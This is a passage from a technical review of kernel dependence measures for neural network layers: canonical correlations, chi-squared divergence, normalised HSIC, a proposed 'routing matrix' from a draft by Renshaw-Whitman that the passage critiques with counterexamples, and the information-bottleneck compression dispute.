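A layer can also pass a lot of information when ρ₁ is small. If 1,000 independent Gaussian signals each reach the layer with a correlation of 0.1, the mutual information is 5.0 nats, although no pair of functions has a correlation above 0.1. The number of correlations above 0.5 is 1 for the rare class and 0 for the thousand signals, so this count ranks the two cases in the wrong order.

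### The sum of squares as a chi-squared divergence

The sum of the squared canonical correlations is the normalised HSIC. Its relation to the distribution of X and H follows from expanding the density ratio

r(x, h) = p(x, h) / (p(x) p(h)),

which equals 1 everywhere if X and H are independent. Scale the canonical functions fᵢ and gᵢ to mean 0 and variance 1. With rich enough kernels, these functions and the constant function form an orthonormal basis on each side, once any missing functions with correlation zero have been added. The coefficient of r on the product fᵢ(x)gⱼ(h) is

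∫∫ r(x, h) fᵢ(x) gⱼ(h) p(x) p(h) dx dh = E[fᵢ(X) gⱼ(H)].

This expectation is ρᵢ when i = j and zero otherwise, so

r(x, h) = 1 + Σᵢ ρᵢ fᵢ(x) gᵢ(h).

The squared length of a function equals the sum of its squared coefficients in an orthonormal basis. Applying this to r − 1 gives

Σᵢ ρᵢ² = ∫∫ [r(x, h) − 1]² p(x) p(h) dx dh = χ².

The integral is the mean square contingency, which is also the chi-squared divergence (χ²) between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals. Fukumizu and colleagues prove the identity for kernel operators, assuming the densities exist and the sum is finite. Mehta and Harchaoui derive it from the conditional mean operator. Less flexible kernels capture only part of χ².

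The identity leads to an upper bound on mutual information, which is the average of log r over the joint distribution. The logarithm is concave, so the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average:

I(X;H) = E[log r(X, H)] ≤ log E[r(X, H)] = log(1 + χ²).

The last step holds because the average of r over the joint distribution equals the average of r² over the product of the marginals. Fukumizu and colleagues give the weaker bound I ≤ χ². *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2024) states the logarithmic version, taken from Gibbs and Su (2002).

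The logarithm makes a large difference when several signals pass through a layer, because 1 + χ² multiplies across independent parts while information adds. If ten independent fair bits pass through perfectly, 1 + χ² is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Its logarithm, 6.93 nats, is exactly the mutual information, whereas the normalised HSIC is 1,023. A plot of raw normalised HSIC therefore exaggerates the difference between a layer that passes ten bits and one that passes nine.

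χ² can be large even when the mutual information is small. If the layer identifies a label with m classes perfectly, all m − 1 correlations are 1, so χ² = m − 1 however rare some of the classes are. For the earlier example of a class with one input in a thousand, log(1 + χ²) is 0.69 nats, almost ninety times the mutual information. With infinitely many classes of probability ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, χ² is infinite but the mutual information is 1.39 nats.

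When the dependence is weak, mutual information is close to half of χ². To show this, Bach and Jordan write r = 1 + e with e small and use (1 + e) log(1 + e) ≈ e + e²/2. The average of e over the product of the marginals is zero, which leaves ½χ².

Duda, Bracha and Przybysz (2025), in *Linear cost mutual information estimation and independence test*, approximate mutual information by a sum of squares without the factor ½. They transform each variable to be nearly uniform between 0 and 1, average products of polynomials in the transformed variables, and add up the squares of these averages. This takes time proportional to the sample size. With enough polynomials, the sum also approaches χ². The factor is missing because they replace log(1 + e) by e, which drops a term of the same order as the answer. For two normal variables with correlation 0.1, the mutual information is 0.0050 nats, while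 χ² is 0.0101.

### The log formula for Gaussian vectors

If X and H are jointly Gaussian, linear CCA gives their mutual information exactly. Whitening each side and rotating it to the canonical directions turns the two vectors into pairs of standard normal variables, one from each side. The pairs are independent of each other, because uncorrelated variables that are jointly Gaussian are independent. The i-th pair has the covariance matrix [1, ρᵢ; ρᵢ, 1], whose determinant is 1 − ρᵢ², and contributes −½ log(1 − ρᵢ²) nats. Adding up the pairs gives

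I(X;H) = −½ log [ det C / (det C_XX · det C_HH) ] = −½ Σᵢ log(1 − ρᵢ²),

where C is the covariance matrix of X and H together. The ratio of determinants is known as the generalised variance.

In 2002, Bach and Jordan published the log formula for Gaussian vectors and also used it as a measure computed from kernel correlations. They cite Kullback (1959) for the determinant expression.

The proof uses the Gaussian assumption twice, to make the pairs independent and to calculate the information in each pair. Pairs of nonlinear canonical functions are generally neither independent of one another nor jointly Gaussian. For a standard normal variable X, the scores X and X² − 1 are uncorrelated, but the first determines the second. Applying the log formula to a nonlinear spectrum counts them as separate sources of information.

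### Three worked examples

In the table, the Gaussian case is a pair of standard normal variables with correlation 0.8. The noisy bit is a balanced binary label that is wrong 10% of the time, and the last row has ten equally common classes that the layer separates perfectly. All the measures use the whole nonlinear spectrum.

| Example | Largest correlation | Correlations above 0.5 | Mutual information | χ² | log(1 + χ²) | Log formula |
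|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian pair | 0.8 | 3 | 0.51 | 1.78 | 1.02 | 1.17 |
| Noisy bit | 0.8 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Ten classes | 1 | 9 | 2.30 | 9 | 2.30 | ∞ |

The canonical correlations of the Gaussian pair are 0.8, 0.8², 0.8³ and so on. Their squares form a geometric series with sum χ² = 0.64/0.36 = 1.78. The first term of the log formula, −½ log 0.36 = 0.51, is the full mutual information, so the remaining terms make the formula overestimate it by 0.66 nats. For any Gaussian pair with correlation ρ, 1 + χ² = 1/(1 − ρ²), so log(1 + χ²) is twice the mutual information.

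The noisy bit has a single correlation of 0.8, so the log formula gives the same 0.51 nats that it gives for the Gaussian pair with linear kernels. The true mutual information is log 2 minus the entropy of the 10% error, or 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. Two relations with the same correlation can therefore carry different amounts of information, even when each has only one mode.

With ten equally likely, perfectly separated classes, the log formula gives an infinite value, because two Gaussian variables with correlation 1 agree in every digit and so have infinite mutual information. The mutual information with a class label is only the label's entropy, log 10. The bound log(1 + χ²) equals this value because the density ratio is 10 wherever the joint probability is positive.

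The log formula overestimates the mutual information in all three examples, but it can also underestimate it, so it isn't an upper bound. Suppose a hidden unit is active for 10% of inputs and a label applies to a different 10%. Their correlation is −0.11, for which the log formula gives 0.0062 nats, but the mutual information is 0.0111 nats. The weak-dependence approximation fails despite the small correlation because it requires a density ratio near 1 everywhere, and the ratio is 0 for the two events occurring together.

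### Kernel generalised variance and kernel mutual information

Bach and Jordan defined the kernel generalised variance as the product of the factors 1 − ρᵢ² over the regularised correlations ρᵢ. To separate mixed signals, they minimised −½ times its logarithm. This quantity is the mutual information between two Gaussian variables with the same covariances as the feature vectors of X and H. Bach and Jordan knew that it was not the mutual information of the original variables.

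They argue that, for one-dimensional variables and without regularisation, the measure has a limit as the bandwidth of the Gaussian kernel shrinks to zero. The limit can be described by dividing the range of each variable into cells, representing each cell by an indicator variable, and replacing the indicators with Gaussian variables that have the same covariances. The limit is the value that the mutual information of these Gaussian variables approaches as the cells get smaller. It agrees with the true mutual information to second order around independence.

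In a test with two known sources, Bach and Jordan plotted the limit and the true mutual information against the angle of the estimated source, and the curves had a similar shape. A similar shape is enough for separating signals, where only the position of the minimum matters, but comparing layers depends on the values themselves.

Gretton and colleagues found a possible problem in the argument for the limit. The derivation requires the bandwidth to be small compared with the cells in one step and large compared with them in another. If the bandwidth shrinks first, the variance of each kernel feature grows without bound because a squared Gaussian kernel does not integrate to 1. The calculated information then tends to zero.

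Their alternative, the kernel mutual information, uses the unwhitened singular values γᵢ of the sample and needs no ε:

−½ Σᵢ log(1 − (Nγᵢ/ν)²).

To find ν, one places a small density curve on every sample point, adds up the curves, and takes the lowest total at any sample point of either variable. The kernel must be the convolution of that density curve with itself. Dividing every term by ν instead of the local density makes each term at least as large, so the result is approximately an upper bound on a density-based estimate of the log formula. The proof assumes one-dimensional variables on bounded intervals, with densities that stay above zero, so it does not cover a layer with hundreds of units.

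Gretton and colleagues also connect the two measures by a parameter θ. At θ = 0 the formula gives the kernel mutual information, and at θ = 1 it gives the unregularised generalised variance, whose negative logarithm is infinite because every sample correlation is 1. Under a condition on the Gram matrices, the value increases steadily with θ. The same data can therefore give any value from the kernel mutual information upwards, depending on the regularisation.

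### Normalised HSIC as an effective dimension

Replacing mutual information with χ² does not solve the problem of a deterministic layer. χ² is infinite whenever mutual information is, because I ≤ log(1 + χ²). For the single tanh unit, dividing the input and output into n matching intervals of equal probability gives χ² = n − 1, which grows without bound as n increases.

Sakamoto and Sato acknowledge that mutual information can be infinite for deterministic layers, and they cite the chi-squared identity to justify measuring normalised HSIC instead. But the identity requires a joint density and a finite sum of squares. A deterministic layer with continuous activations has neither, so the identity can't be used to interpret a finite value of normalised HSIC between X and H.

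The sample estimate is always finite, because regularisation shrinks every correlation below 1. Fukumizu and colleagues compute it as tr(AB), the same sum of squares as in the noise floor. The traces of A and B are d_X and d_H, the effective numbers of dimensions on the two sides. Since the eigenvalues of both matrices lie between 0 and 1,

tr(AB) ≤ min(d_X, d_H).

On the encoder side, the estimate therefore behaves like a count of the directions that are prominent in both Gram matrices.

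The count depends heavily on ε. Suppose H is an exact copy of X, and both use the same kernel, with eigenvalues ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. For the full distribution, the regularised normalised HSIC is 4.7 at ε = 10⁻², 11.3 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 18.0 at ε = 10⁻⁶. Fukumizu and colleagues used ε = 10⁻⁶ in most of their experiments, but they were testing independence, where shuffling the data provides a baseline at the same ε.

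The estimate also depends on the sample size N. As ε tends to zero with N fixed, the estimate for Gaussian kernels and distinct data points tends to N − 1. A batch of 128 images therefore gives an estimate of at most 127. Sakamoto and Sato calculate normalised HSIC on such small batches to save memory when they add it to a training objective, so the values depend on the batch size as well as the network.

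The estimate can fall during training even if the layer has lost no information. Suppose that training gathers the activations into ten equally large clusters, each much narrower than the bandwidth and far from the others. The centred Gram matrix of H then has nine eigenvalues of about 0.1N, and the rest are close to zero. At ε = 0.001, d_H is about 8.9, so the normalised HSIC between X and H cannot exceed about 8.9. Small differences within each cluster may still identify every image exactly. The estimate falls because the geometry of the activations has changed at the scale of the kernel, and reporting d_H next to the estimate would show this.

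On the decoder side, χ² is at most m − 1 for a label with m classes, so the estimate has a finite target that does not depend on the kernel. Fukumizu and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to this target under the same N^−1/3 condition on ε that guarantees that the canonical functions converge.

When each of the ten clusters is one class and the label kernel equals 1 within a class and 0 otherwise, all nine regularised correlations are 0.91 at ε = 0.01 and 0.99 at ε = 0.001. This reduction in ε raises the normalised HSIC from 7.4 to 8.8 and log(1 + normalised HSIC) from 2.13 to 2.28 nats. Both log(1 + normalised HSIC) values are slightly below the true 2.30 nats, so the quantity is no longer strictly an upper bound once regularisation shrinks the correlations. The log formula rises from 7.9 to 17.7 nats, and every further tenfold reduction in ε adds about 10 more.

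## Joining the two halves: how encoder modes connect to decoder modes

The encoder and decoder spectra describe separate relations, so even together they don't show whether the output depends on what the layer keeps from the input. Suppose a layer has two units, one that copies a single-number input x and one that outputs random noise n, independent of x. With linear kernels, each spectrum has one canonical correlation of 1 whether the network's output copies x or n, even though the output is independent of the input if it copies n. Renshaw-Whitman proposes the routing matrix to tell such networks apart.

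### The routing matrix

The construction starts from the singular value decompositions of the two whitened operators:

V_XH = Σⱼ σⱼ uⱼ ⊗ wⱼ and V_HY = Σₖ τₖ zₖ ⊗ vₖ.

The σⱼ are the canonical correlations of the encoder side, and the τₖ are those of the decoder side. The vectors wⱼ and zₖ all belong to the hidden layer's RKHS, so one can take inner products between them. The routing matrix R is the table of these inner products:

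Rⱼₖ = ⟨wⱼ, zₖ⟩.

Whitening gives the entries a simple meaning. Let gⱼ be encoder mode j's function of the activations and qₖ be decoder mode k's. Then wⱼ = C_HH^½ gⱼ and zₖ = C_HH^½ qₖ, so

Rⱼₖ = ⟨gⱼ, C_HH qₖ⟩ = Corr(gⱼ(H), qₖ(H)).

The routing matrix is therefore a table of correlations between two sets of scores, both computed from the same activations. In the example above, R is a single number, which is 1 if the output copies x and 0 if it copies n.

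If multiplying the two whitened operators gives the whitened operator from input to output, then

V_XY = V_XH V_HY = Σⱼ Σₖ σⱼ Rⱼₖ τₖ uⱼ ⊗ vₖ,

because (u ⊗ w)(z ⊗ v) = ⟨w, z⟩ u ⊗ v. Each product σⱼRⱼₖτₖ is then the correlation between encoder mode j's function of the input and decoder mode k's function of the output. In an illustrative diagram, Renshaw-Whitman shows an encoder mode with σ = 0.9 and Rτ = 0.85, which would make this correlation about 0.77. An analyst can also compute the correlation directly from the scores and so check whether the multiplication is valid.

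R also describes how two subspaces of the hidden layer's RKHS lie relative to each other: the encoder subspace, spanned by the wⱼ, and the decoder subspace, spanned by the zₖ. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors orthogonal to those already chosen. The singular values of R are the cosines of these angles. A cosine of 1 means that the subspaces share a direction. A cosine of 0 means that some score on the encoder side is uncorrelated with every score on the decoder side, which Renshaw-Whitman interprets as stored information that the decoder ignores.

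The angles are calculated without the σⱼ and τₖ, so a mode with a correlation of 0.01 counts as much as one with 0.99. They also depend on how many modes the analyst keeps. With 400 samples, Gaussian kernels and distinct values of X, H and Y, each side has 399 modes that span the same space, so all the angles are zero. If the analyst keeps ten modes on each side, the squared cosines sum to 10 × 10/399 = 0.25 on average even when the two subspaces are randomly oriented.

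The regularised algorithm estimates R from dot products between the right singular vectors of the encoder side's matrix M and the left singular vectors of the decoder side's. Renshaw-Whitman instead prints the formula αᵀL̃β, where α and β are the coefficients of the two functions of H. This formula gives the functions' RKHS inner product rather than their covariance, and the two can differ greatly. In the earlier example, X = (s + n, n) and H = (s + m, m) with linear kernels. If Y = m, the input and the output are independent. The encoder side's function of H is s, with weights (1, −1), and the decoder side's is m, with weights proportional to (0, 1). These functions are uncorrelated, so R = 0, but the printed formula gives −0.71 with the normalisation used in the draft's companion script.

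### When the two operators multiply

The decomposition of V_XY depends on the composition rule V_XY = V_XH V_HY. Renshaw-Whitman derives this rule for finite samples from the Markov condition X ⊥ Y | H, using the formula C_XY = C_XH C_HH⁻¹ C_HY, but the Markov condition alone is not enough to guarantee the rule.

For any function g of the output, let r(H) = E[g(Y) | H]. The missing condition is that r belongs to the hidden layer's RKHS. By the Markov condition, Cov(f(X), g(Y)) = Cov(f(X), r(H)) for every f. If r is in the RKHS, the right-hand side equals ⟨f, C_XH r⟩ and C_HH r = C_HY g. Solving for r then gives the formula. If r lies outside the RKHS, C_XH cannot act on it and the derivation fails.

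A small example shows that the rule itself can then fail. Let X take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, let H = X, and let Y = X². The Markov condition holds because H determines Y. With a linear kernel on H, the decoder operator is zero because Cov(H, H²) = 0, so the product V_XH V_HY is also zero. But with a Gaussian kernel on X, the canonical correlation between X and Y is 1. The same three values, treated as a sample, are a counterexample to the finite-sample theorem.

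*The linear conditional expectation in Hilbert space* (2020) explains why this happens. The kernel formula computes the best linear prediction in feature space, which is correct only when it equals the true conditional expectation. In the example, the conditional expectation of Y given H is H², while the best linear prediction from H is the constant 2/3.

*A Rigorous Theory of Conditional Mean Embeddings* (Klebanov, Schuster and Sullivan, 2019) calls the requirement that r lie in the RKHS "rather restrictive". Even independent variables violate it under a Gaussian kernel, because r is then constant and the Gaussian RKHS contains no nonzero constant function. The paper proves that, with centred operators, r needs to lie in the RKHS only up to an added constant, and that a still weaker condition holds for every characteristic kernel. *Bayesian Transfer Operators in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert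 Spaces* (2025) states the original condition and adds that regularisation turns the exact identity into an approximation.

With rich enough kernels, such as Gaussian ones, the exact whitened operators do obey the composition rule. They are then conditional mean operators, and the rule becomes

E[g(Y) | X] = E[ E[g(Y) | H] | X ],

which holds whenever X ⊥ Y | H. The theorem is therefore sound for Gaussian kernels and the full distribution, but an analyst who puts a linear kernel on H can lose whatever the decoder computes nonlinearly.

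### Bypass paths and skip connections

Renshaw-Whitman proposes using the residual V_XY − V_XH V_HY to measure the part of the input that reaches the output without passing through H. Fukumizu and colleagues took a similar approach in *Kernel Measures of Conditional Dependence*, measuring conditional dependence with the same kind of whitened operators. For a deterministic layer and rich enough kernels, the exact residual is zero only if E[g(Y) | X] = E[g(Y) | H] for every g, which is the Markov condition.

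The sample version does not work without regularisation. Exact whitening turns the sample operators into products of projections, V_XH = P_X P_H and V_HY = P_H P_Y, where P_X, P_H and P_Y project onto the column spaces of the three centred Gram matrices. With a Gaussian kernel and distinct activations, P_H leaves every vector whose entries sum to zero unchanged. The product V_XH V_HY is then P_X P_Y, which equals V_XY, so the residual is zero for any data, even if H is pure noise and Y is an exact copy of X.

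Regularisation makes the residual nonzero even when nothing bypasses the layer. Suppose H and Y are both exact copies of X and all three have the same kernel. For a mode with kernel eigenvalue λ, the regularised correlation between X and Y is λ/(λ + ε), while the product of the two halves is its square. The residual is the difference, λε/(λ + ε)², which reaches 0.25 when λ = ε. A nonzero residual is therefore evidence of a bypass only if it exceeds the residual from a comparable case with no bypass.

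In a transformer, skip connections can bypass H if it is the output of a single block, but not if it is the complete residual stream, the running sum from which the rest of the network computes. H must include the stream at every position, not just the last, because later attention layers also use the other positions. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a stream of width 4,096, H has about 4.1 million entries. The Gram matrix stays N by N, but a Gaussian kernel on that many entries may give nearly the same value for every pair of different texts.

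For an example of a bypass, suppose the stream is a single number x, H is the output of a block that computes x², and the network outputs x + x². The network's output depends on the sign of x, which H does not determine.

The routing matrix of a single block does not measure the block's incremental contribution, although Renshaw-Whitman suggests that it would. If a block adds 0.001x to a stream that already contains x, linear kernels give σ = R = τ = 1, even though removing the block would change the output by only 0.1%. The correlations are perfect because the block's output and the stream both depend on x.

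### Replacing the output with a score

The encoder decomposition does not involve Y, so an analyst can compute it once per layer and reuse it for many outputs. Renshaw-Whitman suggests the next-token logits (the scores a language model converts into word probabilities), the logit of a single word, a truthfulness probe and a toxicity score. Each output needs only a new decoder decomposition and gives its own routing matrix.

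A single numerical score with a linear kernel has only one decoder mode, so R is a single column. If the score is a function of H and the kernel on H is rich enough, the exact decoder function is the score rescaled to variance 1. Each entry of R is then the correlation between the score and one encoder function of the activations.

Renshaw-Whitman also proposes comparing the columns for two behaviours to find out whether the behaviours use the same encoder modes. However, if the layer is deterministic and the whitening is exact with rich enough kernels, the result does not depend on the encoder modes. These modes form a complete basis for the functions of H, so the dot product of the two columns equals the correlation between the two scores. If toxicity and truthfulness scores have a correlation of 0.3 over the dataset, their routing columns have a dot product of 0.3 at every layer that determines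 both scores.

The draft also contains a shortcut for a score L(Y) that depends only on the original output:

V_{X,L(Y)} = V_XY V_{Y,L(Y)}.

This applies the composition rule again, with Y in the middle, so the kernel on Y must be able to approximate functions of L(Y). If Y is symmetric around zero and the score is Y², a linear kernel on Y makes the right-hand side zero even when X determines the score. Rerunning the decoder side with the new score avoids this.

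### Keeping only the top modes

Suppose an analyst keeps the top k₁ encoder modes and the top k₂ decoder modes. Renshaw-Whitman gives two formulas for the error in V_XY. The largest singular value of the error is at most

σ_{k₁+1} τ₁ + σ₁ τ_{k₂+1},

and the sum of its squared singular values equals the sum of (σⱼRⱼₖτₖ)² over all pairs in which the analyst dropped at least one mode.

The upper bound on the largest singular value of V_XY is uninformative when the exact encoder correlations and τ₁ all equal 1, because the bound is then at least 1 and no singular value of V_XY exceeds 1.

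This truncation is generally not optimal, according to a later remark in the draft, although the draft's summary calls it optimal. Suppose the encoder correlations are 0.9 and 0.6, there is one decoder mode with τ = 0.8, and R = (0, 1)ᵀ. Keeping only the top encoder mode then loses the whole dependence between input and output, a correlation of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, while keeping only the weaker one loses nothing. The error formula is still useful because it identifies which encoder mode to drop, provided that the entries of R are well defined.

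### Repeated correlations

The entries of R are well defined, up to sign, only if the canonical correlations on each side are all different. When several are equal, any rotation of their modes gives an equally valid decomposition. Equal correlations are normal on the encoder side of a deterministic layer, where all the exact correlations equal 1 if the kernels are rich enough.

The earlier layer with four inputs shows the effect. Its inputs are pairs of signs (x₁, x₂), and its units output x₁ and x₁x₂. Let the network's output be the product of the two units, which is x₂, and use Gaussian kernels on X and H. Three encoder modes have correlation 1, and one possible choice for them is x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂. With this choice, R = (0, 1, 0)ᵀ, so only one encoder mode appears to contribute to the output. Another choice is (x₁ + x₂)/√2, (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and x₁x₂. This gives R = (0.71, −0.71, 0)ᵀ, so two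 encoder modes appear to contribute equally, even though the network and the data are the same.

The principal angles don't depend on this choice, but they are uninformative here. If the encoder modes span all the functions of H, they also span the decoder subspace, so every singular value of R is 1. Information that the layer stores but the output doesn't use then appears only as extra rows in R. The draft's two linear systems, with eight and four hidden units, illustrate this. Both compute approximately the same map to three outputs, but Renshaw-Whitman expects their routing matrices to differ. If all the weight matrices and the end-to-end map have full rank, one routing matrix is 5 by 3 and the other is 4 by 3, but both have arbitrary entries and three singular values, all equal to 1.

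Regularisation removes the ambiguity by making the correlations unequal, but the resulting modes depend partly on the kernel. If X, H and Y are exact copies with the same kernel, the encoder and decoder modes are both the kernel's eigenfunctions, and the routing matrix R is the identity for every positive ε. A nearly diagonal routing matrix can therefore come from regularisation.

### Invariance and completeness

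A useful description of a network should not change when someone relabels or rotates the hidden units and adjusts the next layer's weights to compensate. Renshaw-Whitman proves that R is unchanged under every map of the activations that preserves all kernel values. For a Gaussian kernel, these maps are the rotations, reflections and translations. The draft's summary makes the stronger claim that R is unchanged under any invertible linear map of the hidden units.

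The stronger claim is true with exact whitening, because R contains correlations between functions of H, and with a linear or Gaussian kernel an invertible linear map of H doesn't change the set of available scores. The claim fails for the regularised matrix that the algorithm computes. Suppose two independent inputs of variance 1 reach a layer that copies the first and multiplies the second by 0.1, and the output is the sum of the two original inputs. With linear kernels and ε = 0.01, R is (0.82, 0.58)ᵀ. Dividing the second unit by another 10 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but R becomes (0.995, 0.10)ᵀ, which makes the second input seem almost unconnected to the output.

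Together, σ, τ and R do not determine the computation up to a change of coordinates on H, contrary to the summary's claim. Two networks provide a counterexample. Each has two inputs and one hidden unit, and outputs that unit's value, but the hidden unit copies the first input in one network and the second input in the other. With linear kernels, σ = τ = R = 1 for both networks, yet no change of coordinates on the hidden unit converts one into the other.

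The theorem in the body of the draft avoids this counterexample by adding the input modes uⱼ and the output modes vₖ to the list. Its proof shows that two systems with the same full list have whitened operators that differ only by a rotation of the hidden layer's RKHS. Renshaw-Whitman acknowledges that, for nonlinear kernels, such a rotation need not correspond to any map of the activations. Whitening also discards the scale of the output, so networks that output H and 5H have the same full list under linear kernels.

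### Comparing networks and comparing kernels

To compare two networks, the draft proposes checking whether they have similar spectra, then whether they use similar input and output modes, and then whether their routing matrices agree after aligning the modes. Let P_X contain the inner products between the two networks' input modes, and P_Y those between their output modes, with a row for each mode of the first network. If the modes span the same spaces and the correlations match, agreement means R₁ = P_X R₂ P_Yᵀ. Renshaw-Whitman transposes P_X instead of P_Y. The resulting product is undefined for the draft's linear systems because one has five encoder modes and the other has four.

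The draft measures how much two networks differ in overall behaviour by the Hilbert-Schmidt norm of the difference between their operators V_XY. With linear kernels, this distance is zero between a network and a copy whose outputs are twice as large. Without regularisation, it can be infinite for continuous outputs and Gaussian kernels, because each operator then has infinitely many singular values equal to 1.

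Renshaw-Whitman also proposes a test for nonlinear features, based on the fact that enlarging the RKHS on H cannot lower the exact canonical correlations. The test compares the encoder spectrum computed with a linear kernel on H to the one computed with a Gaussian kernel, and treats any gap as nonlinear structure that linear probes miss. But even a layer that only copies a single continuous number shows this gap, because the linear kernel gives one correlation of 1 and the Gaussian kernel gives infinitely many.

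### The toy examples

In the draft's only neural network experiment, the ReLU networks with 32 and 8 hidden units both learned the function

y = sin(x₁) + ½ cos(2x₂) + 0.3 sin(3x₃)

and reached similar test losses. Renshaw-Whitman used the median bandwidth for the Gaussian kernels. Besides the slower decay of the wider network's encoder spectrum, the draft reports that its routing matrix was more nearly diagonal and that the narrower network's had more off-diagonal structure. The suggested explanation is that a narrow layer forces modes to mix.

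The draft gives no canonical correlations, routing entries, values of ε or results from repeated training runs for this experiment. It states only that the companion script verifies the predictions. Because regularisation alone can make R diagonal and nearly equal correlations can scramble it, the reported difference doesn't show that the two networks organise the computation differently. Training several networks of each width would show whether the pattern is consistent, and applying the same analysis to randomly initialised networks would show how much of it comes from layer width alone.

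Another example compares two finite-state transducers, simple machines that process a string step by step. Both add 1 to a binary number, turning 0111 into 1000. One works from right to left, flipping bits up to and including the first 0. The other marks the rightmost 0 on a first pass and flips the bits on a second. Renshaw-Whitman gives no measurements but predicts that the routing matrix would be nearly diagonal for the right-to-left machine. For the two-pass machine, the encoder correlations should be large and the decoder correlations small during the first pass, and the reverse during the second.

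Exact canonical correlations would not show this pattern. The draft defines H as the machine's full configuration, including the contents of the tape, and that configuration determines the final output at every step. Adding 1 to an n-bit number, with overflow wrapping to zero, gives each input a different output, so the configuration also determines the input. With rich enough kernels, both machines therefore have 2ⁿ − 1 correlations equal to 1 on each side at every step, or 15 for four-bit numbers. Only a more restrictive kernel or regularisation could separate the two algorithms. If H contains only the machine's internal state, the Markov condition fails, because information can also reach the output through the tape without passing through H.

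The draft gives formulas for a process with a hidden binary state that switches with probability p at each step, and observations that are wrong with probability e. For windows of L past observations, it gives the top canonical correlation between past and future as (1 − 2e)²(1 − 2p)^(L−1). With e = p = 0.1 and L = 5, this is 0.26. That is too low, because the last past observation and the first future one already have a correlation of (1 − 2e)²(1 − 2p) = 0.51, and a longer window cannot lower the top correlation.

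Renshaw-Whitman published the report as a working draft on the blog Fruit of Preterition. As of December 2026, there appears to be no later version and no test on a language model.

### From one layer to the next

Renshaw-Whitman's summary claims that the unwhitened singular values can only decrease with depth while the routing matrix absorbs all structural change. To derive the first part, let the next layer compute H₂ = Φ(H₁), and let K_Φ be the composition operator, which takes a function g to g(Φ(·)). Since g(H₂) = (K_Φ g)(H₁), the cross-covariance operators satisfy C_XH₂ = C_XH₁ K_Φ. Multiplying by K_Φ cannot raise any singular value by more than a factor ‖K_Φ‖, the operator's norm, so

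γⱼ(C_XH₂) ≤ ‖K_Φ‖ γⱼ(C_XH₁).

The same bound holds on the decoder side. The singular values therefore cannot grow if K_Φ is a contraction, meaning its norm is at most 1. Renshaw-Whitman states this condition in the theorem and suggests checking it for each architecture.

For Gaussian kernels, the norm is infinite for almost every layer of interest. Ikeda, Ishikawa and Sawano (2019), in *Composition operators on reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces with analytic positive definite functions*, consider maps between spaces of equal dimension and a class of kernels that includes the Gaussian. They prove that K_Φ is bounded only if Φ is affine (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). In the Gaussian case, the matrix must also be invertible and must not lengthen any vector. A layer that applies tanh or ReLU is not affine, so the theorem gives no bound for it.

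Ikeda and colleagues also show that the adjoint of K_Φ sends the feature vector of h to the feature vector of Φ(h). This leads to a stronger objection for every kernel with k(h, h) = 1 for all h, including Gaussian and Matérn kernels, because both feature vectors then have length 1. An operator with norm at most 1 that preserves the lengths of a set of vectors also preserves the inner products between them, which here are kernel values. If K_Φ is a contraction, the layer must therefore leave every kernel value unchanged. The Gram matrices of H₁ and H₂ are then identical and no singular value changes, so contraction cannot explain the decay for these kernels.

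Renshaw-Whitman suggests that smooth activations such as GELU, combined with Matérn kernels and spectral normalisation (scaling a weight matrix so that its largest singular value is 1), would satisfy the contraction condition. But GELU's slope reaches 1.13, above the draft's limit of 1. In *Koopman-based generalization bound*, Hashimoto, Sonoda and colleagues (2023) study composition operators on Sobolev spaces, whose kernels belong to the Matérn family. They show that K_Φ is bounded if the activation is sufficiently smooth, has an inverse, and neither stretches nor shrinks distances by more than a fixed factor. GELU doesn't meet these conditions because it first falls and then rises, so it has no inverse.

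For an invertible weight matrix W, their bound on the norm has √|det W| in the denominator. The matrix diag(1, ½) satisfies spectral normalisation, but its bound is √2, and halving all the units of a ten-unit layer gives a bound of 32. The bound equals 1 for orthogonal matrices, which preserve all distances. *Unified generalization analysis for physics informed neural networks* (2026) uses composition operators on a different function space and assumes they are bounded.

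The singular values can also increase from one layer to the next. Suppose X is 1 or −1 with equal probability, H₁ = 0.1X, and the next layer computes tanh(20H₁). With a linear kernel on X and a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 on both layers, the unwhitened singular value rises from 0.10 to 0.65, because the layer moves the two activations further apart. With a linear kernel on the layers, some layers are contractions, such as one that halves every activation, but these can shrink the singular values without losing any information.

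The draft's claim that the routing matrix R rotates from layer to layer also fails. If Φ is injective and the kernels are rich enough, the same scores are available from both layers, so R stays the same, apart from the arbitrary choice of modes. Renshaw-Whitman's algebra gives the same result, since moving to the next layer rotates the wⱼ and the zₖ together, which preserves their inner products. The draft itself uses this fact to prove that R does not depend on the hidden layer's coordinates.

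A weaker result about depth does hold with rich enough kernels. The exact canonical correlations with a fixed target Y cannot increase from H₁ to H₂, just as those of H cannot exceed those of X. Renshaw-Whitman uses this inequality to ask how well one network's hidden layer could support another network's task. The encoder gap is the canonical correlation between X and the target minus the one between H and the target. In the earlier example with noisy labels, the merging layer leaves an encoder gap of 0.8 − 0.57 = 0.23, which no later layer can reduce. With a linear kernel, the gap can be negative. For example, if X is symmetric around zero and both the layer and the target equal X², the correlation with the target is 0 for the input and 1 for the layer.

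## What kernel dependence measures have found in trained networks

Researchers have mostly measured a trained layer's dependence on its input and on the label with normalised HSIC, the sum of the squared canonical correlations, without examining the individual modes. Many chose it because of a dispute about whether networks discard information about their inputs during training.

### The compression dispute

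Tishby and colleagues introduced the information bottleneck around 2000 as a principle for choosing a representation H of an input X. A good representation keeps information about the target Y and discards the rest, so it minimises I(X;H) − βI(H;Y). In this objective, one extra nat about Y offsets β extra nats about X.

In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby applied the principle to neural network training and reported two phases, as Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2018) recount in *"Dependency Bottleneck" in Auto-encoding Architectures*. In the first, the information between the hidden layer and the output rises as the training error falls. In the second, the information between the input and the hidden layer falls. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby suggested that this compression helps the network generalise to new data.

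Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that the compression came from the measurement. The earlier study had estimated mutual information by dividing the activations into bins. Saxe and colleagues argued that the estimate fell because the activation function saturates, which pushes most activations into a few bins.

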